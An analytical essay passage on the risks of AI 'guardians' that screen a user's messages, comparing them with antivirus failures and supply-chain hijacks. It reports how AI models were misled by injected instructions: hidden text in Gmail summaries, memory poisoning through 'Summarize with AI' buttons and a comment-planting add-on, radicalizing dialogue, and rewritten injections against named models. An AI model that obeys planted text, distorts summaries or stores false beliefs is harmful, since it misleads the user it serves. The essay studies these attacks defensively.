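Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) said that security companies would get a private preview of the platform in July 2025. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. It covers activity in the file system, running programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager (which tracks system resources). Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) adds that Windows can recover if a product or one of its rules causes a problem during startup, which would address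 the repeated crashes of 2024.

Eight companies have announced products that use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike expects to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft will also offer a preview of Defender, and the others are scheduled for the first half of that year. Cimpanu (2026) writes in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that the products will rely far less on kernel drivers but won't all give them up. CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer calls the platform a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection. Most customers therefore still depend on their existing kernel drivers in early December 2026.

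The change reduces the amount of outside code that can crash Windows, but makes security companies depend more on Microsoft, which competes with them through Defender. Cimpanu reports that Microsoft involved its rivals in the design partly to avoid accusations of favouring its own product. The change would not have prevented McAfee's mistake, because a product in user mode can still make Windows block a file that Windows needs.

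Having a guardian comment on messages instead of blocking them has a similar effect. If it crashes, Ruth still gets every message and loses only the comments, but this change doesn't make the comments any more accurate.

### One update to millions of guardians

Suppose a regulator discovers that a batch of blood pressure tablets is contaminated and texts everyone who may have received them, asking them to stop taking the tablets and call a helpline that day. That morning, the company that makes Ruth's guardian sent out a new rule against scammers who frighten people with false medical alerts, and the rule also matches the regulator's text. Every guardian with the new rule blocks the text or labels it a probable scam. Most of Ruth's friends cannot tell her about it because they use the same guardian.

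The average error rate would not reveal this danger. Suppose ten million people have guardians that each block one true message in a hundred. If the guardians make their mistakes independently, each recall notice still reaches about 9.9 million people, who can tell the other 100,000. If the guardians all make the same mistakes, which would be another common-cause failure, one notice in a hundred reaches nobody. The average error rate is 1% in both cases.

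Retraining the model could cause the same problem as a new rule, and the cause would be harder to find. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the crash to one field in one file. If a retrained model began to distrust medical alerts, its makers might find no single line to correct and would have to restore the old version, losing whatever the new one had learned about real scams.

A guardian's mistake would also be much harder to notice than a crash. On 19 July 2024, 8.5 million computers visibly crashed, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes. Ruth would go on taking her tablets, unaware of the alert. Her guardian's maker would see the new rule blocking many medical alerts, but it would see the same thing if the rule were stopping a real wave of scams. The regulator might be the first to suspect a problem, because hardly anyone had telephoned about the alert.

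This weakens the case for staged release, which works only if someone notices the fault in the first group. CrowdStrike watches each group for crashes, slow computers and sudden jumps in false alarms. A guardian's maker could send the new rule to 100,000 people, receive no complaints because none of them knew what they had missed, and then send it to everyone else. An advisory guardian would do somewhat better, because its users would see the recall notice beside a mistaken warning and a few would report the error to the regulator. But in the warden experiments, some people followed mistaken warnings about honest advice, so other users would probably ignore the notice.

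Once technicians had removed the faulty file, a crashed computer worked as it had before. But if a guardian mistakenly blocks the recall notice and delivers it a week late, Ruth will have taken the tablets for another week. If it blocks a true report about a candidate and corrects the mistake after the election, she will have voted without seeing the report.

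## Antivirus software used as a way in

CrowdStrike's faulty update was an accident, but attackers have also used security software to get into the computers it protects. An antivirus program is an attractive target because it opens every file that arrives, runs with more privileges than almost any other program, and installs whatever its maker's update server sends. A guardian would likewise read every message, have access to its user's accounts, and receive new rules and models from its maker.

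### Flaws in the code that opens files

To check a file, a virus scanner has to look inside it. Many programs arrive compressed by a "packer", which changes how they look, so the scanner needs code to unpack them. It also needs code to take apart PowerPoint and other complicated formats. An attacker can design a file to confuse this code.

In June 2016, a researcher in Google's Project Zero team published a set of critical flaws in Symantec's security products, including its Norton brand (Ormandy, 2016). The ones he described in detail were buffer overflows, in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it. Writing past the end of a block can give an attacker control of the computer, whereas CrowdStrike's driver read past the end of a list and crashed Windows.

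Symantec's design made these errors more dangerous. On Windows, some of the unpacking code ran in the kernel. The software also inspected everything the computer read or wrote, so an attacker only had to email a file or send a link, and the victim did not have to open either. Ormandy warned that an attack could spread from computer to computer by itself. Symantec used the same core engine throughout its range, so the flaws affected 17 products for large organisations and eight for consumers and small businesses (Fortune, 2016).

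Ormandy also found that Symantec had borrowed code from open-source projects and had not updated it for at least seven years. During that time, other people had published dozens of flaws in the code, some with working attacks. Project Zero had found similar problems in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye, so Symantec was not unusually careless.

Project Zero gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, according to eWEEK. Symantec released an update on the day Ormandy published his findings, and the update fixed eight flaws by eWEEK's count (2016). Some of the products could not update themselves, so administrators had to update them. For the longer term, Ormandy recommended more disciplined development and sandboxing, or running risky code in a confined process that can do little harm if an attacker takes it over. He demonstrated what an attacker could do but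 did not report any attacks on customers.

Ruth's guardian would need similar code to open the PDFs, pictures and compressed folders that people send her. A flaw in that code could let an attacker in no matter how well the language model judged the contents, and the text itself might also mislead the model. Ruth deletes most junk mail unread, but the guardian would process every attachment in it. Unless the designer isolated the code that opens attachments, an attacker who exploited a flaw in it could reach her accounts.

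### Antivirus that intercepts encrypted traffic

When Ruth visits her bank's website, her browser sets up an encrypted connection and checks a certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. The encryption also hides the page from any security product that monitors network traffic. Some products get around this by connecting to the bank themselves, decrypting and inspecting the page, and passing it to the browser over a second encrypted connection. The browser accepts this without a warning because the product added its own certificate to the browser's trusted list during installation. But the browser no longer receives the bank's certificate, so Ruth depends on the security product to check it properly.

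In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), Durumeric, Ma and colleagues measured how often HTTPS connections were intercepted and how this affected security. Each browser offers a characteristic set of encryption options when it opens a connection. If a connection is labelled as coming from Firefox but the options offered are ones Firefox never uses, other software has probably made it. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016. They then compared the security of each intercepted connection with what the user's browser would have provided alone.

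| Connections to | Share intercepted | Intercepted connections made more secure | Made less secure | Severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping websites | 6.2% | 4.1% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Sites using Cloudflare, a content delivery company (US only) | 10.9% | 14.0% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

"Severely broken" means an attacker between the user and the website could decrypt the connection. Interception sometimes improved security, mainly for people with outdated browsers, but it reduced security much more often.

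Antivirus products caused only some of this damage. At the shopping sites, they accounted for 58 per cent of the interceptions that the researchers could trace to a type of software, while employers' network filters accounted for 35 per cent. These filters made 62.3 per cent of the connections they intercepted less secure, a higher share than average. Nearly half the intercepted Firefox connections came from Android apps that the researchers could not identify.

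Their laboratory tests give more direct evidence about products for personal computers. Of 20 antivirus, parental control and similar products, 18 made the connection less secure and ten introduced severe flaws. Several of the ten did not check certificates properly, which could let an impostor pass as Ruth's bank. The tests date from early 2016, so they are weak evidence about current versions. The study looked for vulnerabilities and did not count how many attackers used them.

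Vendors took this risk for a modest gain. Durumeric and colleagues point out that antivirus software on a computer can already examine a page after the browser has decrypted it, and urge vendors to reconsider interception. Norton Security and Microsoft's Windows Defender were among the products that did not intercept.

A guardian's designer faces a similar choice. If the guardian fetches the trading platform's website and gives Ruth a summary, her browser never connects to the site and cannot warn her about a bad certificate, so the guardian has to check the certificate itself and tell her the result. If the guardian instead reads the page after her browser has loaded it, she keeps the browser's protection.

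### Two hijacks of eScan's updates

Attackers have hijacked the updates of eScan, an antivirus product from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies, at least twice. *GuptiMiner* (Milánek and Rubín, 2024), a report from the competing antivirus company Avast, describes the earlier case. eScan downloaded its updates over an unencrypted connection. Attackers intercepted the connection and replaced the genuine package with a malicious one, which eScan installed and ran with its own privileges. The malware put backdoors, or hidden means of entry, into large company networks and also used infected computers to mine cryptocurrency. Milánek and Rubín saw possible links to Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, but could not establish how the attackers were able to intercept the connection.

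The companies disagree about how long this lasted. Avast's earliest sample dates from April 2018, and Milánek and Rubín report that eScan confirmed a fix on 31 July 2023. eScan says it solved the problem in 2018–19, after about 18 support requests, and has received none about it since. The lack of later complaints is weak evidence, because the attackers built the malware to keep eScan working normally, so most victims would not have noticed a problem.

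On 20 January 2026, attackers got into one of eScan's regional update servers and put a malicious file there for customers to download. An encrypted connection would not have protected them, since the file came from the genuine server. Kaspersky, another competitor, reports attempted infections on hundreds of machines, mostly in South Asia, in *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026), but it could count only machines it monitored. eScan confirmed the break-in and told SecurityWeek (*eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*) that the file had been available for about two hours and had reached a small subset of customers, but it would not say how many.

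eScan's software ran the file even though its digital signature was invalid. The malware then tried to block further updates and to make eScan ignore the folders where Windows and most programs are stored. It also kept changing the "last updated" date on eScan's screen to the current date, so even a user who checked would have thought the protection was up to date. Because the malware had cut off updates, eScan could not repair these computers automatically, and customers had to ask its support team for a repair tool.

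eScan disputes parts of the public account, particularly that of Morphisec, the security company that disclosed the attack. It says that it detected the break-in before anyone reported it and found no sign that further malware had reached customers. Kaspersky's analysis shows that the attackers had designed their programs to fetch more malware, which does not prove that any arrived.

### The Trivy scanner

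The most damaging confirmed case of 2026 involved Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known security flaws. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their software. The computers that run these builds often hold the passwords and digital keys for publishing the software, so anyone who controls the scanner may be able to steal them.

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, traces the attack to a misconfiguration that exposed an access token in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and the attackers used those to return on 19 March. They published a malicious version of Trivy and altered 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs the scanner automatically, so developers who requested a version they had used for years received malicious code. Aqua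 began removing the files about three hours later, though some users could still have received the altered component until the next morning. On 22 March, the attackers got back in and published more malicious code.

The malicious component stole credentials before running the real scan, so developers got the results they expected and had no obvious reason to suspect anything. GitHub, the website that hosts the code, even labeled the altered versions "Immutable".

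One victim was the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers had obtained a key to the Commission's cloud account through a version of Trivy that arrived as a normal software update. They took the key on 19 March and could explore the account for five days before the Commission received its first alerts on 24 March. They stole about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content, from websites belonging to as many as 71 Commission departments and other EU bodies. A criminal group published the data on 28 March.

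Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how the attack also spread through LiteLLM, their company's software library for working with AI models. LiteLLM's build system automatically fetched a compromised version of Trivy and ran it where it could read the credentials for publishing new releases. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed available for about 40 minutes. The security company Mandiant said the whole campaign had affected more than 1,000 cloud software environments, according to Hartman (2026) in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*.

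Dholakia and Jaff have since begun to separate security scans from publishing, replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones, and wait before adopting new versions of other people's software. Aqua advises developers to identify the component by a fingerprint calculated from its exact contents, because an attacker can redirect a version label but not a fingerprint. Aqua's commercial product was unaffected because the company builds it separately and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

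A thief who hijacked Ruth's guardian could do the same thing. The guardian might keep warning her accurately about everyone else's scams while it copied her messages to him, so no test of its warnings would reveal the theft.

### Whether the protection is worth the risk

Defenders of security software can reply that it stops attacks every day and that attackers rarely turn it against its users. Kaspersky describes malware delivered through a security product's updates as very unusual. The 2026 eScan hijack is known to have reached hundreds of machines, while ordinary malware infects computers constantly. The reply is probably right for most users, but the evidence for it is thin.

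Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed studies of how well security measures work and found that no authority collects this evidence or ranks the measures. The two measures that consistently came out best were reducing the number of systems that attackers can reach and installing security fixes promptly. Antivirus software complicates both, since it adds code that attackers can reach, and the updates that fix it can also carry an attack. According to Computer Weekly, a report by the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan linked automated hardening (setting computers up securely by default) to a larger reduction in risk than tools that detect attacks on individual machines. This supports hardening computers first, but it does not show that the detection tools do more harm than good.

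Researchers in Montreal tried a more direct method, modelled on clinical trials. As Polytechnique Montréal describes it, 50 people used monitored laptops for four months while the researchers recorded infections, the users' behaviour and the performance of the antivirus software. Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018) argue in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* that long field studies like this are more realistic than other tests of security products. A trial of this size can measure everyday protection, but it is too small to measure rare disasters. Fifty people over four months amount to only about 17 years of use, so if hijacked updates harm one user in 10,000 each year, the chance of even one case occurring during the trial is roughly 1 in 600.

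A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rare disaster. Let *p* be the share of users whom a product saves from a serious attack each year, after allowing for the protection they would have had without it. Let *f* be the share of users a hijack reaches, *T* the average number of years between hijacks, and *s* the number of times worse a hijack is than the attacks the product prevents. Leaving aside false positives and other costs, the product does more good than harm when

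p > s × f / T

Suppose an antivirus product saves 1 per cent of its users from infection each year, and a hijack is no worse than an ordinary infection. If each hijack reaches every user, the product is worth having only if hijacks happen less than once a century. If hijacks happen every four years, about the rate of the known eScan cases since 2018, the product is worth having as long as each one reaches fewer than 4 per cent of users. eScan said the 2026 hijack reached a small subset of users, which suggests it may have met that condition, but nobody outside the company can check without customer numbers.

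For a guardian, *s* could be much larger. An ordinary scammer gets one chance to deceive Ruth about one thing, but someone who controls her guardian can read all her messages and influence what she believes about any of them. If such a hijack is ten times as bad as the scams the guardian stops, and the other figures stay the same, one that reaches everyone must happen less often than once in a thousand years. Limiting *f* would help, but having separate brands of guardian would not limit it if they shared an underlying model, as Symantec's products shared an engine.

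*p* has to measure only what the guardian itself contributes. If Ruth already phones Daniel before sending money, a guardian that catches the fake investment tip saves her nothing. The warden experiments did not measure how many bad decisions a guardian would prevent in a year of ordinary life, and we would have to subtract the good decisions it discouraged from that number.

People would also need a way to detect hijacks in order to estimate *T*. Avast and Kaspersky could study the attacks on eScan because malware leaves files and network traffic that other companies can examine. The Commission's staff saw unusual activity in their cloud account. A guardian hijacked to be slightly gentler towards one candidate might leave no such traces. Outsiders could look for the change by sending the same messages to several guardians and comparing the responses, but an attacker who targeted only certain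 users might still escape notice. A long period without known hijacks would then be poor evidence that guardians were safe.

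## Assistants misled by the content they read

An attacker may need only a well-chosen sentence to misdirect a guardian, because a language model receives its instructions and the content it is examining as one stream of text. The attackers who turned antivirus software against its users needed a programming error or access to someone else's server.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When Ruth's guardian checks a message, the model receives a single long text containing the maker's standing instructions, Ruth's requests, the message, and any relevant web pages or stored notes. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, the model should follow the maker and the user, and treat everything else only as data. In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in the data and the model follows it anyway.

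An email program can display the words "delete all messages" without deleting anything, because its commands come from buttons and menus. A language model has no separate channel for commands. Developers train it to give priority to instructions from its maker and user, but a cleverly worded message can sometimes overcome this learned tendency. This weakness is harder to fix than a flaw in a virus scanner's code, because the model's readiness to follow plain-language instructions is also what makes it useful.

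Most assistants encounter hostile text only occasionally, but a guardian's job is to read it before the user does, and attackers know this. In Anderson's terms, the checkpoint is not tamper-proof, because the attacker's words enter the same text as the rules for judging them. The guardian also can't ignore every instruction it reads. It has to notice the instruction to pay by Friday in Daniel's message to Ruth, because that is evidence of a scam, without following it.

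Such attacks can do three kinds of damage. The guardian may take a wrong action, such as forwarding Ruth's bank statements to a stranger. It may give her a distorted summary, such as an evening digest that describes the trading platform as regulated. Or the attack may have a lasting effect on the guardian's beliefs, so that it considers the platform reliable and judges every later message about money on that basis.

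### A false warning in Gmail summaries

On 10 July 2025, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) disclosed a flaw that let the sender of an email distort its summary. Figueroa was writing for 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI products. A researcher had shown that the sender could include invisible text addressed to Gemini, the model that summarises emails in Google Workspace. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added whatever the sender had dictated. In the demonstration, this was a warning that the recipient's password had been stolen, with a telephone number to call. The recipient saw a harmless email and an alert that seemed to come from Google.

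Figueroa rated the risk as moderate. Attackers could send such emails in bulk, but each victim had to ask for a summary and then call the number. A protected channel like the Orange Book's trusted path would not have helped, because the false warning came from the real Gemini in its usual place on the screen.

Four weeks earlier, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) had described the company's existing defences: classifiers that filter malicious instructions out of emails and files, extra text reminding the model to keep to the user's task, and the removal of suspicious links from summaries. Gemini also asked users to confirm risky actions and told them when it had blocked something. Link removal and confirmation requests did not apply to the demonstration, which used a telephone number instead of a link and changed Gemini's words without making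 it take any action.

Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google responded to the disclosure with much the same list, although Google had published the list before the disclosure. In August, Google told Knutsson that it was deploying updated safeguards and had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack (*Google AI email summaries can be hacked to hide phishing attacks*, 2025). Neither article describes a fix specifically for invisible text.

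Figueroa's suggestions included stripping invisible text before the model reads an email, and checking finished summaries for telephone numbers and urgent security language. Engineers can specify and test the stripping exactly, and it would stop the attack he described, but not one that put the same instruction in plain view near the end of a very long email, which is the kind people ask an assistant to summarise.

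By April 2026 Google was describing defence against indirect prompt injection as permanent work, not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Google's staff and outside researchers search for new attacks, software generates variants of each one, and engineers use the variants to retrain the defences. When an attack is urgent, a configuration change can block it before the retrained models are ready. Antivirus companies work in much the same way, so the maker of a guardian would face the same choice as CrowdStrike between releasing updates quickly and testing them first.

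### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next about details such as their user's job, preferences and standing requests. If an attacker gets a false note into this memory, the assistant will treat it as something its user wanted it to know. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were already trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, and some of the links also arrived by email. Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source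 or something similar. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security company. Free tools for making such buttons were advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

This could still have misled a model that ignored every instruction in web pages, because the text arrived as the user's own request. Ruth would have clicked the button, but she wouldn't have written the text and probably wouldn't have read it.

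Microsoft counted attempts to plant notes in assistants' memories, but did not measure how many assistants had stored one. The effect varied between assistants and over time. Several behaviours that people had reported earlier in Microsoft's own Copilot no longer occurred. Copilot now filters known attack patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users inspect and delete what it remembers. But Microsoft thinks users may not realise anything is wrong, and would not know how to check if they did.

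With these buttons, the trading platform would no longer need to pay the guardian's maker for gentle treatment. It could put a button on its website and capture users' guardians one at a time, without the maker knowing.

### Corrupting memory with social media comments

A filter can recognise an outright order to remember something, but *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) tested an attack that hides the order. The target was OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its user's computer. Every day it read popular social media posts and their comments, summarised them, and saved notes to consult in later work. The researchers built a private social network from public Reddit discussions so that no real users would see the attack.

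They then wrote 7,000 comments that began on the topic under discussion and drifted into an opinion about a brand, a celebrity rumour, a policy or a politician. The comments contained no instructions for the agent. Those came from an add-on for summarising social media, which the user had to install. The add-on recognised the attacker's comments by a hidden statistical pattern in their wording and had the agent save them with a note on which future decisions they were relevant to.

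Since the comments contained no instructions and the add-on contained no opinions, security checks found little wrong with either. One filter flagged all 7,000 comments when each included an explicit command, but only seven without the commands. Eight scanners for malicious add-ons did not flag the add-on, and it also passed the checks at OpenClaw's official store.

The researchers asked the agent for recommendations and opinions, and measured how often its answers matched the attacker's view. Across six smaller models, the match rate averaged 17.9 per cent with a clean memory and 97.9 per cent with a poisoned one. With GPT-5.5, it rose from 41.8 to 91.0 per cent.

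The planted notes also affected emails that the agent drafted for its user. When the user had expressed no view, at least 93 per cent of drafts from both models tested favoured the attacker's view. When the user had stated the opposite view, GPT-5.5 weakened it in at least 87 per cent of drafts. A guardian compromised this way would misinform Ruth and also misrepresent her to her friends.

A model's existing knowledge gave some protection. Seo and colleagues planted notes in a model's memory supporting 200 conspiracy theories about famous events. The model endorsed one of the 200 with a clean memory and 28 per cent with the planted notes. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, the figure rose to 63 per cent. A guardian is therefore probably easiest to mislead about things it has no other information about, such as a trading platform whose website is nine days old.

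The comments had little effect without the add-on's special features. When the researchers removed both the selection of comments and the added notes, 3 to 22 per cent of one model's answers matched the attacker's view, depending on the subject. The average was 11 per cent, below the same model's 21.6 per cent with a clean memory. The headline results are therefore stronger evidence of the danger of installing an unknown add-on than of the danger of reading comments.

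A smaller test used 120 real Reddit discussions and no attacker. With an empty memory, the agent showed a particular bias in 45 per cent of its answers. The share was 55 per cent when it had stored a summary of all the comments, a difference that could be due to chance, and 73.3 per cent when it had kept only the comments on one side. Whoever decides what an agent remembers may therefore influence it more than the people who write what it reads.

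Seo and colleagues also built a filter that examines each note before the agent stores it. It caught 82.1 per cent of the planted notes overall, but only 63.0 per cent of the political ones. If an attacker planted ten notes and the filter judged each independently, the chance that at least one got through would be 86 per cent (1 − 0.821¹⁰ = 0.86).

The filter wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of harmless comments, but the researchers had chosen neutral ones. Much of what Ruth would want her guardian to remember is not neutral. Daniel's sincere opinions about farming may look just like planted ones, so a filter strict enough to keep out propaganda could also stop the guardian from remembering what her friends think.

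### Arguments fitted to an agent's attitudes

An attacker might also change an agent's position by arguing with it. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between two copies of a language model. One copy, the target, played one of 3,309 characters, each with the age, religion, politics and other traits of a respondent to a large American survey. The other copy, the influencer, tried to make the target's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns.

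Before the main conversation, the influencer found a belief that mattered to the target, such as that spending time outdoors improves well-being. The target also picked a belief it considered unimportant from a list, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The influencer then tried to influence one of the two beliefs. In control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

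Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give to the cause. They also asked whether it accepted violent protest and whether it would go to war. They kept these questions out of the conversation so that answering them would not affect later turns.

By the end, the influencer had raised all six measures above the control level even for the unimportant belief, although support for violent protest rose only slightly, and only after about ten turns. The effects were consistently larger when the influencer built on a belief the target already cared deeply about. The target also became more extreme about a related belief the influencer had not been told to promote, while its answers about the unimportant belief stayed comparatively stable. The researchers compared seven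 tactics, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims, and none was best on every measure.

The main experiment used only Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that is far weaker than the best current models. Seckin and colleagues repeated the basic comparison on two more open models and got similar results, but did not repeat the tests of individual tactics. Rewording the question about going to war changed the answers. Some targets dropped their role and replied that an AI has no feelings or money, but removing those replies did not change the overall pattern. The researchers say that AI agents are not models of humans and that the study does not show how easily people could be radicalised.

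There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the findings to guardians. The target was playing a character, had no user to protect, and never spent any of the money it offered. It also took part in the conversation, whereas Ruth's guardian would usually only read her exchanges with other people. Nobody tested whether the target would keep its new position when challenged or in a later conversation.

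Still, the finding about beliefs the target already held raises a difficulty for Gwern's proposal, because a guardian that copies Ruth's attitudes would also copy the ones an attacker could exploit.

### Why a changed belief is hardest to notice

A wrong action usually leaves a trace, such as an email in the sent folder or a payment on a bank statement. The designer can also make the guardian ask before it does anything serious. A distorted summary is harder to spot, but the original message still exists, so Ruth or another program can compare the summary with it.

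A lasting change in the guardian's beliefs gives Ruth much less to compare. Suppose the guardian reads a planted comment in January and tells her in March that the trading platform has a good reputation. The message she received in March may contain no hidden instruction, and the guardian's summary of it may be accurate. Only its opinion of the platform is wrong, because of a comment that Ruth never saw or has forgotten. If she asks again, she will probably get the same answer, which may reassure her.

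Looking through the stored notes may not help either, because the add-on in the memory experiment recorded each planted comment as an opinion seen on social media, as an honest summariser might. Microsoft advises users to ask an assistant for the reasons and references behind a suspicious recommendation. This could expose a crude planted instruction, but only if Ruth already finds the recommendation suspicious, and even then the guardian may cite the source that someone told it to trust.

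Seo and colleagues could detect the change because they also asked an agent with a clean memory the same questions. A guardian's maker could similarly have it answer some of Ruth's questions twice, with and without its stored notes, and show her where the answers differ. Many of the differences would be legitimate, since memory is meant to change later answers. Ruth would have to work out which ones came from her own wishes, and do so often enough to catch a bad note before it affected a decision.

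### How well defences hold against attackers who adapt

Tests of prompt injection have often used a fixed collection of attacks. *AutoPI* points out that this measures resistance to those attacks, while a real attacker can change the wording until something works. Even fixed attacks succeed fairly often on some tests. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks on undefended agents succeeded, and no model openly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs.

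In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much adapting an injection raises its success rate. The team, from the AI search company Perplexity and two American universities, collected 38,675 web pages containing injections, most of them from live websites. They gave seven models tasks that involved reading such pages. When an injection failed, other models analyzed the failure and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives the success rates against five of the seven models.

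| Model under attack | Original injection | After rewriting | Rewritten, aiming for a false answer | Rewritten, aiming for an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The first column is encouraging because it suggests that most injections now on the web fail against these models. The last two columns are more worrying for a guardian than for an assistant that books flights, because a guardian's main job is to give answers, and attackers found it much easier to make the strongest models give a false answer than take a wrong action. For 28 per cent of the tasks, the attackers eventually succeeded against all seven models, so consulting several brands of guardian might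 protect Ruth less than she expects.

The attackers had the advantage of watching how the model behaved after each attempt. A thief could get the same advantage by practising on his own copy of Ruth's guardian.

Chen and colleagues also found that a model can recognise an injection and still follow it. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked separately. This is one reason to separate the part of an assistant that reads a message from the part that decides what to do about it.

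A separate check for injections also produces false positives. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models at this task, wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of harmless pages. A small detector that the researchers trained for this task wrongly flagged 1.4 to 7.4 per cent, depending on the page's format. But they tested it on pages from the same collection they used for training, so it may do less well on other pages.

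In the newest study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that attacks written by people in a public competition now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models. They then had 16 AI agents work in teams and share notes on what had worked. The agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios to make a model take an unrelated and usually harmless action, such as recording made-up health readings while it was booking a tutor.

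Gemini 4 Argon withstood the attack in 66 scenarios. The six other models, which were earlier Gemini versions and open models from other companies, withstood it in one to ten. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is "quite far from solved" and that developers should not rely only on training the model.

These figures probably overstate the danger to someone using a finished product. The researchers switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, and a model may resist a harmful instruction more strongly than a pointless one. A separate test used an older Gemini model and different scenarios, with all the defences switched on. A version of the attack succeeded in 6 of those 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

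The attacker's ability mattered too. Against a weaker Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon held out through the first 150 attempts in nearly every scenario. Against another copy of itself, it did so in 87 per cent of scenarios. Christiano argued that a guardian could cope with an attacker of similar ability. Here the defender usually held out against its equal, but the attackers won in about a third of the scenarios when given all 320 attempts.

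These evaluations all measure whether a model obeys instructions it should ignore. A model with a perfect score could still read a hundred comments praising a trading platform, none containing any instructions, and conclude that the platform was popular.

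## How far AI summaries and rebuttals move their readers

A guardian can mislead its user even if nobody attacks it, by getting a fact wrong, leaning towards one side of an argument, or leaving out something important. Users are most exposed when they read the guardian's version instead of the original, and people usually want a summary so that they don't have to read the full text.

### Apple's news alerts

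In December 2024, some iPhone users read in an alert with the BBC's logo that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Apple's AI had produced this false claim when it condensed a BBC notification. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts under the BBC's logo. One, sent before the world darts final was played, said that Luke Littler had won it. The other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports that in January a summary of Washington Post notifications began "Pete Hegseth fired", when Hegseth was still only a nominee for defence secretary.

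The BBC complained in December about Apple's AI-generated news summaries. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised to make the AI's role clearer, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. After more criticism, it turned the summaries off for news and entertainment apps. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple kept summaries for other apps but put them in italics and warned that they might contain mistakes.

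A darts fan could have spotted the Littler mistake immediately, and anyone could have checked the others against the BBC's or the Post's headlines. The mistakes also concerned famous people and appeared under the name of a news organisation that had good reason to complain. If Apple's software had left out half of a story, the BBC might never have heard about it.

### Testing answers about the news

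The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC in mid-2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them, and at least one problem of any size in 81 per cent.

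| Criterion | Answers with a significant problem | Example | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Gemini credited claims about the Los Angeles fires to CBC but linked only to other sources | Look at the links |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death | Read the answer carefully |
| Context | 14% | Copilot used an article about a debate on Chinese exports and gave only one side | Read the article |
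| Separating opinion from fact | 6% | Copilot presented the White House's account of its tariffs as fact | Read other coverage |
| Adding opinions | 6% of answers that used the broadcaster's reporting | Perplexity called Trump's tariff formula "politically motivated", which its sources did not | Read the sources |

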